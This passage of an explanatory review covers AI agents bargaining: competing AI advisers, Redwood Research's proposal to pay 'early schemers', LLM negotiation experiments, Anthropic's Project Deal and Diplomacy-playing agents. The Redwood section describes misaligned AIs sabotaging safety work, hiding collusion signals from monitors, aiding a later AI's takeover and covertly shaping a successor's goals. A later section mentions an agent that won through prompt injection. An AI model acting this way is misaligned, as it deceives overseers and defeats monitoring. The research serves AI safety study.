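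In simulated competitions between up to six AIs, the user never did worse than the theory guarantees, and adding a second AI often helped her considerably. But the theory assumes a very capable user, who uses every AI optimally and draws correct conclusions from what it tells her. It also assumes that AIs keep to fixed rules of conversation, which Collina and colleagues expect to become less realistic as AIs gain memory. Most importantly, the AIs in this model can affect the world only through the user's decisions, and an AI that could act without her permission would have less reason to compete for her trust.

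A second problem appears when users want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, show that a similar guarantee can hold for every user if developers can tailor an AI to each person. It can fail if each developer must offer everyone the same AI, because a developer may then withhold information from all its users to stop a few of them from acting on it. In one example, a user gets 1 for a correct choice and 2/3 for a safe option. A single developer is willing to inform her when she is its only user. When a second user arrives whom the developer wants to keep on the safe option, it tells both of them nothing, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. That example has no competing developers, but the paper also includes one that does, in which the AIs reveal almost nothing useful.

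### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Humans could also try to get an AI's help directly by offering it a deal. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers an AI that secretly has its own goals and sabotages safety work when it can, but is too weak to take over. Redwood calls such an AI "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The danger comes from a more capable AI that developers will build later, perhaps with the early one's help.

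Humans would offer money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend it on anything harmless, such as computing power to work out what it values. In return, it would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, report security flaws, and disclose any signals that AIs use to collude when one of them monitors another. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

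The early AI's alternatives determine how much humans must offer it. It could try to help the later AI take over, but it would gain from this only if the later AI won and then served the early one's goals. The two might happen to have the same goals, though Redwood thinks this unlikely if training can produce a wide range of goals. The later AI might reward the early one out of gratitude or principle, but they cannot agree on terms in advance. The early AI could also try to shape its successor's goals in secret. But its own developers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it would have to do better than they did while hiding its work.

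Suppose the future is worth 100 units, and humans have a 60% chance of keeping control without the early AI's help and a 70% chance with it. The AI's alternatives are worth 0.7 units to it in total. Humans promise to give the AI x units if they keep control. They gain if 0.7 × (100 − x) is more than 60, so they can offer up to about 14 units. If the AI fully trusts them, it gains when x is more than 1, so any promise between 1 and about 14 units benefits both sides.

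This surplus comes at the expense of the later AI, whose chance of taking over falls from 40% to 30%. Redwood Research describes the situation as a coalitional game in which the early AI can side with humans or with the later AI. Humans have the advantage in communication because they can make the early AI an offer before the later AI exists. They would lose much of this advantage if several misaligned AIs existed at once and could talk to each other.

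A deal with the later AI would be much harder. If it has a 40% chance of taking all 100 units, it can expect 40 on average from attempting a takeover, and humans would gain at most 40 from its cooperation. If each unit is worth as much to the AI as the last, there is no surplus to share unless a takeover attempt would destroy something. A deal could still work if the AI cared much more about having some resources than about having all of them.

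The main obstacle is that the AI may not believe the offer. If it thinks humans will keep their promise with probability t, it needs x to be more than 1/t. That means more than 2 units at t = 0.5 and more than 10 at t = 0.1. Below about 7%, it needs more than humans can give, so there is no bargaining range. Humans cannot always solve this by offering more, because the AI may suspect that an implausibly generous offer is a trick.

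The AI would have good reasons to doubt its developers' offer. Once it admitted to being misaligned, they could retrain it and give it nothing in return. By default, it also wouldn't remember the negotiation, though they would. Developers also train AIs on invented facts, so the AI may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. It also couldn't sue if they broke the deal, because it is not a legal person.

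Redwood Research suggests several ways to raise t. With a foundation run by carefully chosen trustees, the AI would not have to rely on the company that made it. Small deals with immediate payment would help build a record of kept promises, and developers could guarantee not to exploit what the AI revealed while negotiating. The AI's own promises are also hard to verify, since it could hand over a few security flaws and keep the best one. But it collects the escrowed money only if humans are still in control when payment is due, so a deal it trusts gives it a reason to want humans to stay in control.

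## Laboratory experiments: stronger and weaker language models bargaining

In the theories so far, the modeller sets each side's bargaining power. Researchers can now measure something close to it by letting two language models bargain and recording what each one gets. In these experiments, the more capable agent runs on a newer, larger or higher-tier model, but has no extra money and the same available moves as its rival.

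### How the experiments work

A researcher gives two models prompts, or written instructions, that make one the buyer and the other the seller. Each prompt includes a goal, such as getting the lowest price, and a private number, such as the buyer's budget or the seller's cost. The models take turns making offers, usually with a message in ordinary language, until one accepts or they run out of rounds.

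Suppose a seller's cost is $60 and a buyer can pay up to $100. A deal creates a surplus of $40, and a price of $85 gives the seller $25 of it, or 62.5%. If the talks fail, both get nothing, so the seller's share mostly reflects the bargaining rather than either side's fallback.

Researchers also record the deal rate (the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement) and how often a deal loses money for one side, as a price of $105 would in this example. When a contract covers more than a price, they also measure efficiency, the share of the largest possible surplus that the two agents achieve together. The same models can rank differently on these measures. For example, a seller that always insists on $99 takes nearly all the surplus from each deal but may close very few.

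### A stronger and a weaker model from one company

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models. They used a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

In their game, a shop orders goods that cost the supplier $30 each to make and resells them for $60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds. Demand will average either 80 or 40 units, and only the shop knows which. If it is 80, the best order is 80 units, which creates an expected surplus of about $2,160. The payment determines how the two sides split it. Both agents also learn from their prompts how much each loses by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of delay reduces the value of a profit by 10%.

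Each model first bargained with a copy of itself. The percentages show the buyer's average share of the surplus.

| | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% |
| **Google** | Gemini-3-Pro: 54% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44% |
| **Alibaba** | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% |

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of these games. Flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. But flagship models also took the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for baseline models. Fully rational agents would have needed only 1.25. After losses from delay, flagship and baseline models both keep about 65% of the surplus. Liang and Xu conclude that capability creates value, but this holds only where delay reduces the surplus only slightly,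 as may be the case for agents that exchange offers in seconds.

The tiers differed more clearly in reliability. Agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money, yet 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models ended in such a deal, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. Usually the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the one baseline model that can reason at length before it answers. The other two are also the oldest models in the experiment, so their errors may have causes other than the lack of reasoning.

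Liang and Xu paired a stronger model, GPT-5.2, with a weaker one, GPT-5-mini, in 480 games. The table shows the buyer's share in each pairing.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles. It got 64.8% of the surplus as the seller and 52.3% as the buyer, an average of about 59%, partly by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds and the seller earned $931 on average. With the roles reversed, the talks lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680.

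The size of the advantage depended on the opponent, though. Upgrading the buyer raised its share by 10 points against a GPT-5-mini seller but by less than 3 against a GPT-5.2 seller. Mixed pairs achieved as much of the surplus as matched ones, so in this game unequal capability changed who gained from the deal without making a deal less likely. But the result comes from a single pair of models made by one company.

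### Why rank does not settle the result across companies

Liang and Xu then played the three flagships against one another in 1,440 games, all of which ended in agreement. The next table adds the results of each flagship playing itself and again shows the buyer's share. (The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the averages they report.)

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
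|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro buys** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max have the same rank but get quite different results. Qwen3-Max gets the best terms of any buyer from all three sellers, but it also gives away the most as a seller. Averaged over both roles, Gemini-3-Pro gets about 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 gets 54% against Qwen3-Max.

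Liang and Xu infer that bargaining power depends on the counterparty and is not a fixed property of a model. The table supports a simpler explanation, in which each model has one score for buying and another for selling. Adding the buyer's buying score to the seller's selling score reproduces all nine shares to within 3 points. The results are therefore fairly predictable, but only with both scores for each model, so a single capability rank is not enough.

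Finding a good contract also seems to be a different skill from claiming a large share of the surplus it creates. When they played themselves, Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus and GPT-5.2 achieved 98.2%, but Qwen3-Max did worse than GPT-5.2 when they bargained with each other. The models' bargaining habits, seen in their written reasoning, may explain this. Gemini-3-Pro typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max, when selling, mostly made counter-offers a little above its costs. These habits may come from each company's training methods, but the experiment cannot identify the cause. Persuasive language alone does not explain the differences between companies' models, which persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers.

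Liang and Xu also say that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. Their games do not test this directly, because none paired a weaker model from one company with a stronger one from another. The games do show that models of equal rank can get unequal shares, but those models may not be equally capable, since "flagship" only describes a model's place in its own company's product range.

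### Earlier evidence on size and costly mistakes

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain over 50 real products, including cars, homes and electronics. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Every model bought from and sold to every other under five different budgets, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

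A separate test used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions got better prices in both roles, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the study. Because all six versions belong to one family, this test is better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison of different companies' models.

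The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. Changing the buyer altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. The later GPT pairings show a smaller difference in the same direction. Changing the seller moved the split by about 11 points on average, and changing the buyer moved it by about 7. The gap may be large in Zhu and colleagues' games because both sides start from the retail price, so a seller can keep most of its profit by refusing to lower the price.

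To estimate what a weak agent loses, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which all seven pairings they examined reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6.1% when buying from a copy of itself and 17.4% when buying from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 got 3.0% when buying from DeepSeek-R1. In money, the weak buyer paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and the weak seller accepted about 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe the 14% as a loss of earnings, but it is a fall in price, so the loss of profit is larger. If a product cost the seller 70% of its retail price, giving the 17.4% discount instead of 6.1% would cut the profit by almost half, from about 24% of the retail price to 13%.

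Which model bargains best depends on the measure. In the full set of games, o3 was the strongest overall on price but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

Some agents also violated their price limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. Stronger models mostly did better, though o3 went over budget in 2.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4%. In other negotiations, buyers with large budgets revealed them and then paid more than the retail price. Some weak buyers kept asking for a discount until the rounds ran out, even though the seller had named its final price.

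GPT-4o-mini did well here but often made loss-making deals in the supply-chain game, probably because bad deals were harder to recognise there. A buyer with a budget only has to compare two numbers, while the shop had to work out its expected revenue under uncertain demand. An agent that is safe in one kind of negotiation may therefore not be safe in another that looks similar.

### Whether models bargain as theory predicts

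In bargaining theory, the more patient side usually gets more because its rival loses more from each refusal. The agents in the supply-chain game only partly followed this pattern. When two copies of the same model bargained, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the patient side and 0.4 for the other, buyers got 71% of the surplus if they were the patient side and 40% if they were not. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%. All nine models stayed closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

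Liang and Xu also found that five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt understated their owner's patience. In standard theory, looking impatient weakens a bargainer. But agents whose prompts described a less patient owner also settled sooner, which may have made up for their worse terms.

A strong alternative to a deal should also help a bargainer. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use one. Their agents negotiated the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In earlier experiments with the same limits, the median price people agreed on was $230,000, midway between the two. Four small OpenAI models, each negotiating against itself, reached median prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

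Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell at any price during a recession. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while a weak one had a growing family and no other options. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, were as follows.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
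|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong seller** | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| **Weak seller** | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| **Strong buyer** | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| **Weak buyer** | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Sellers with more leverage should get higher prices, and buyers with less leverage should pay more. Only one of the eight comparisons shows the expected effect, the one for buyers' leverage with GPT-4.1-mini. Five show no difference, and both comparisons for o4-mini show the opposite effect. Removing the description of the house and its neighbourhood lowered GPT-4.1-mini's price by at least $5,000 in every scenario, more than any change in leverage did.

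This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the prompts described the alternatives only in words and did not change the two price limits, which are the numerical fallbacks the theory relies on. A buyer with a good alternative should have a lower maximum price, but here it was still $235,000. The prompts for both strong and weak buyers also set a target price of $225,000, which may be why so many deals closed at that price. The experiment shows only that these language models responded poorly to verbal cues about leverage.

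Knowing about the other side should also help an agent bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car. The two sides had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. A seller who learns that the buyer cares most about fast delivery can offer it in exchange for a higher price. The team ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions and scored each agent's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract).

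| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The drop in the seller's score is small enough to be due to chance, but the seller clearly did not gain. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same result.

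The informed agents understood what they were told. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their reasoning were correct. But sellers used this knowledge mainly to please the buyer. They gave up the car model or interior they preferred and got almost no price increase in return (less than $1,000 on average). Among deals for sedans, the first price named by either side was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price.

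Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring each agent to write down, before every offer, what it would concede and what it wanted in return. This did not make the contracts more efficient, and when both sides were informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The researchers may have encouraged some of the generosity by telling agents in the prompts that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none. But they also told informed agents to use the other side's priorities as leverage, which the agents mostly failed to do.

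In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that private information did help a supplier in a simpler game, where price was the only term. The supplier's cost and the most the purchaser would pay were 40 and 120 in one version, and 70 and 150 in the other. In each version, the supplier was given one of four levels of information: nothing extra, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, firm information that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or that same firm information plus the purchaser's maximum price.

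The supplier's share of the surplus was highest when it knew the maximum, at 56% (a price of about 85) with the first pair of limits and 68% (about 124) with the second. Less information had no consistent effect. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in one case and raised it in the other, and with the second pair of limits, firm information about urgency led to almost no deals. Because Huang and colleagues ran each of the eight versions only three times, and their published data do not show which runs belong to which version, we should treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

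The two results on information may be compatible. A maximum price is a single number, which a supplier can use by opening just below it. Ten ranked priorities are useful only to an agent that can plan exchanges over several turns. The sellers in Zhu and colleagues' games made similarly simple use of a number, raising their demands once a buyer had revealed a large budget. If this explanation is right, current agents can exploit a rival's limit more easily than its preferences.

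### What the experiments can show about capability

Because the researcher chooses which model plays each role, these experiments can show that replacing one model with another changes the result, but not which property of the model is responsible. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, for example, may differ in size, training data and the behavior that training rewarded. The Qwen2.5 comparison comes closest to varying size alone, but larger models may also follow the same instructions more closely.

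Theories of unequal computing power compare agents that differ only in how much they can calculate. Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move in a bargaining experiment. More reasoning shortened the talks but did not change how the two sides split the surplus. However, both sides always reasoned at the same level, so the experiment cannot show what an agent would gain by reasoning more than its rival.

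The goals in these games also come from the prompt. A seller that gives too much away may lack skill, or it may have learned in training to be agreeable even when the prompt tells it to maximise profit. If today's models concede because they are agreeable, a misaligned AI bargaining for its own goals could do much better than these results suggest.

Finally, neither of the two parties in each game can use force, turn to a third party or bind itself to a demand. Under Nash's solution, an agent could gain by weakening its rival's fallback, but in these games both fallbacks stay at zero whatever the agents do. GPT-5.2's 59% share against GPT-5-mini is therefore evidence about trade under rules that someone else enforces. It is only weak evidence about what a stronger agent would demand if it could shut the weaker one down.

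## Field tests: agents of different strength trading for people

The models in those laboratory experiments bargained over invented goods, and the results had no consequences for real people. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents running on the company's model, Claude, buy and sell personal belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what happened when some agents ran on a weaker model than others.

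### How the market worked

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave it $100 to spend. The agents posted goods, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's Slack, without consulting the employees.

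Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees did not know that the models differed, or which market's deals would be carried out. After they filled in a survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and they exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The trades between unequal agents were therefore all hypothetical, and no employee lost money by having Haiku.

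### What the stronger agent was worth

The table compares Opus with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The 95% ranges are approximations calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | 95% range | p-value |
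|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells (percentage points) | +6.6 | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so the advantage on each side was 12% to 13% of the mean price. A simpler comparison gives a similar answer. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35.

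The result for the number of deals is the firmest, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared each person with themselves. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, these estimates may overstate its effect on price. Part of its advantage might then come from searching the market rather than bargaining, though the owner would benefit either way.

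In the real market, each employee took part in about 5.4 deals. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a stronger agent would have been worth about $14 to its owner, plus whatever the owner gained from two extra deals.

### Whether people noticed

The survey asked employees to rank what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345). On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

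Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. The survey is consistent with this but too small to establish it, because the result would have been significant only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus. The quality of a set of trades also depended on more than price. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

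Still, these employees could compare results across all four markets, which a normal customer could not do. One agent sold a bike for $38, while another got $65 for it from the same buyer. A customer whose agent got $38 would usually have no way of knowing that a higher price was possible.

### How far the result carries

Because the same people and goods appeared in every market, differences between owners are unlikely to explain Opus's advantage. The size of that advantage could be quite different in other settings. The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that he wanted to seem nice and "not a haggler", which may have narrowed the gap between the models. The lack of adversarial pressure may also have narrowed it, if weaker models are easier to trick. Most prices were below $20, so the experiment provides little evidence about negotiations over houses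 or salaries.

Both models came from one company, and Liang and Xu's games between rival companies' flagships showed that a model's rank can be a poor predictor of its share. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells access to its models and benefits if customers believe a stronger one pays for itself. But it published its data and full statistical results, so outsiders can check the analysis.

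### Whether instructions matter

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude identify these employees from the interviews and found no significant benefit from the instruction. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43). The items also sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher, and adjusting for that reduced the difference to about $1 (p = 0.275). When buying, employees who gave this instruction paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778). The agents could follow instructions about style, as one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

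Anthropic says that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but its data are too imprecise to support this. The 95% range for the effect of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid runs from about $3 less to about $4 more, so aggression might save a buyer as much as using Opus did. Adjusting for asking prices also removes one way instructions could work. If the hard bargainers' goods were no better than other people's, their instructions succeeded by raising the asking price.

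Two studies in which people wrote their agents' instructions found large effects. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked participants to write a "strategic playbook" for an agent negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Participants wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. They earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 of surplus their agents won on average, which gave everyone the same goal.

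In *Agentic Interactions*, participants' characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and a numerical summary of what they wrote explained 63%. Some of that 63% may be due to chance, because such a summary contains many numbers. Gender and personality helped to predict results even though the agents had no information about either. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

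For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The first version of the paper covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, and a later version covers more than 180,000 negotiations. Each agent played against every other in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Participants wrote their agents' instructions without seeing the exact scenarios, so the instructions had to work in a range of situations.

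Another model, GPT-4.5, scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations, where the sides could trade one term for another, they also earned more points overall. When they reached a deal, they got less from it than cold agents, while dominant agents got more. These are correlations, since participants chose their own style and those who chose warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated.

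Some instructions worked in ways that had little to do with tone. One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, which means sending text that another model follows as if its own user had written it. The agent asked its rivals to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. Another agent, told to analyse both sides' priorities before negotiating and keep the analysis hidden, earned the most points in the rental and job scenarios. Both ran on the same model as the agents they beat.

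The findings may differ from Anthropic's because the studies tested different things. Anthropic looked only at aggression, whereas Imas and colleagues' 63% covers everything in the text, including opening offers and rules for walking away. Anthropic's method may also have evened out differences in machine fluency, because Claude asked everyone similar questions and Anthropic prepared the final instructions. Agents in the other two studies also got nothing if talks broke down, so a style that kept the other side talking was valuable, whereas an agent in Anthropic's market could try another buyer.

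The studies also disagree about whether better models get better results. Imas's slides on the car study report that better models made "not much of a difference", and Shah and colleagues found that better models did not negotiate better. In both studies, two known parties haggled over a single price. Opus also had to find suitable partners among more than 500 listed items, which may have given a stronger model more chances to do better. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues found that larger models did better even when haggling over one price.

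### Unequal agents and unequal people

If better agents get better terms, people who can afford such agents may grow richer at the expense of those who can't. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that people with more resources might dominate others through their agents. Project Deal supports the premise that better agents get better terms, but Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the experiment doesn't show who would buy the better ones.

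The value of a better agent depends partly on the stakes. An advantage of 12% is worth about $2 on a $20 item but $2,400 on a $20,000 car, enough to justify paying a great deal for an agent. It is unclear whether the percentage holds for larger purchases, and Imas and colleagues' result for better models in a car sale suggests it may not. The number of deals also matters. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale. Such companies can spread the cost of an excellent agent over thousands of contracts, while a small supplier might use one a few times a year. The largest gap may therefore be between organisations and individuals rather than between rich and poor consumers.

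Pattison and colleagues reply that existing inequalities may be no less troubling, and that agents could reduce some of them. Agents might give ordinary people the kind of help from lawyers and brokers that now goes mostly to the wealthy, and weaken the power of online platforms over their users. Even a mediocre agent could help a tenant who would otherwise accept the first rent offered. Agents did not narrow the spread of results in the car study, which is some reason to doubt that they would reduce inequality. But that study compared agents with people who were already negotiating, so it does not show how agents would affect people who otherwise wouldn't negotiate.

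Pattison and colleagues discuss a possible remedy, a baseline service that gives everyone access to an agent. This could prevent the worst mistakes, such as the loss-making deals that older models accepted in the laboratory, but it would do less about the advantage of having a better agent than the other side. By Anthropic's estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a sale would raise the price by only $0.23, because the seller's gain and the buyer's gain almost cancel out. A baseline agent as good as everyone else's would therefore remove most of the price disadvantage, but the disadvantage would return as soon as some people bought something better. Even with the same model, people who are bad at giving instructions could do worse, although an interview like Claude's might help them.

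Who provides the baseline agent also matters. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* distinguishes "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies as a bowling alley supplies shoes, from agents that customers bring. A platform can cheaply give every user an agent, but it may design that agent to serve the platform's interests. Users would find this hard to detect if they cannot tell a strong agent from a weak one.

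The other remedy is to give agents credentials that show their capability, so that people can limit their own agents to dealing with others of similar ability. But a credential based on the model would not have distinguished the prompt-injection agent in the MIT competition from its victims, because they ran on the same model. A test of the whole agent would be better, but a single score may not be enough, since Liang and Xu's flagship models needed separate scores for buying and selling. Owners of strong agents would also have a reason to make them do badly on the test, so that they could trade with weaker agents.

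Matching also reduces the number of possible partners. The ruby reached $65 partly because several buyers wanted it, and a seller restricted to buyers with similar agents might attract only one. A tenant who wants a particular flat has only one possible partner, the landlord, and a rule against unequal matches could protect the tenant only by blocking the deal or making the landlord use a weaker agent.

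## Observed groups: coalitions in games, experiments and one incident

The agents in Anthropic's market traded in pairs and had no reason to join forces against anyone. In a larger group, an agent may also have to decide whom to side with and whether to keep its word afterwards. Researchers first studied this in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances.

### Cicero and its human allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. The powers start out nearly equal, so a player needs allies to advance. Players negotiate before each turn, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Alliances tend to end in betrayal because each player aims to win alone.

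Early Diplomacy programs negotiated in a simple artificial language, but Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, used ordinary English. It used a strategic model to choose its moves and a language model to write messages that fitted them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

That record does not show whether Cicero won by planning or by talking. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers but only three copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send only random messages from old games. Messages about moves helped most, but they gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages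 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. When playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. When playing Italy, which needs closer coordination between fleets and armies, it averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people.

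To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiations began. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the other player adopted it and had not already planned to. People persuaded one another in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts.

People also trusted Cicero less. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They marked about 5.3% of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2.0% of those to other people (45 messages). Yet Cicero may have been the more reliable partner. A program that compared promises with moves found a broken commitment in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. About half the cases it flagged were false alarms, though, so this small difference is uncertain.

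The players knew that an AI was taking part and could usually tell which opponents it controlled. Their distrust may therefore explain its weak persuasion as much as anything it wrote. If people distrust AIs in general, an AI seeking human allies will have to overcome that distrust even when it keeps its promises.

### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

Meta built Cicero specifically to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models with no special training in the game. Each model played France in 20 games against the same set of opponents. Larger models scored higher on average, and the smallest, with 24 billion parameters, scored lowest. France is the easiest power to play, so the scores measure how well a model uses a good position, not how well it would survive in a weak one.

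Some coalition theories predict that weaker players will unite against the strongest. OpenAI's o3 mostly avoided this. It typically built a large army, yet the other players still rated their relations with it as good. Kimi-K2, the other top scorer, had much worse relations with its opponents.

When both models then played without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), up from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) with negotiation. These p-values imply wide margins of error, so the change in o3's lead could easily be due to chance. If the change is real, one explanation is that promises to allies had held o3 back.

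Diplomacy can show how well agents manage alliances, but not how readily they would form them in other settings. Its rules make it hard to advance without allies, and both the human players and the text in a model's training data create an expectation that allies will eventually turn on each other.

### Six agents choosing partners

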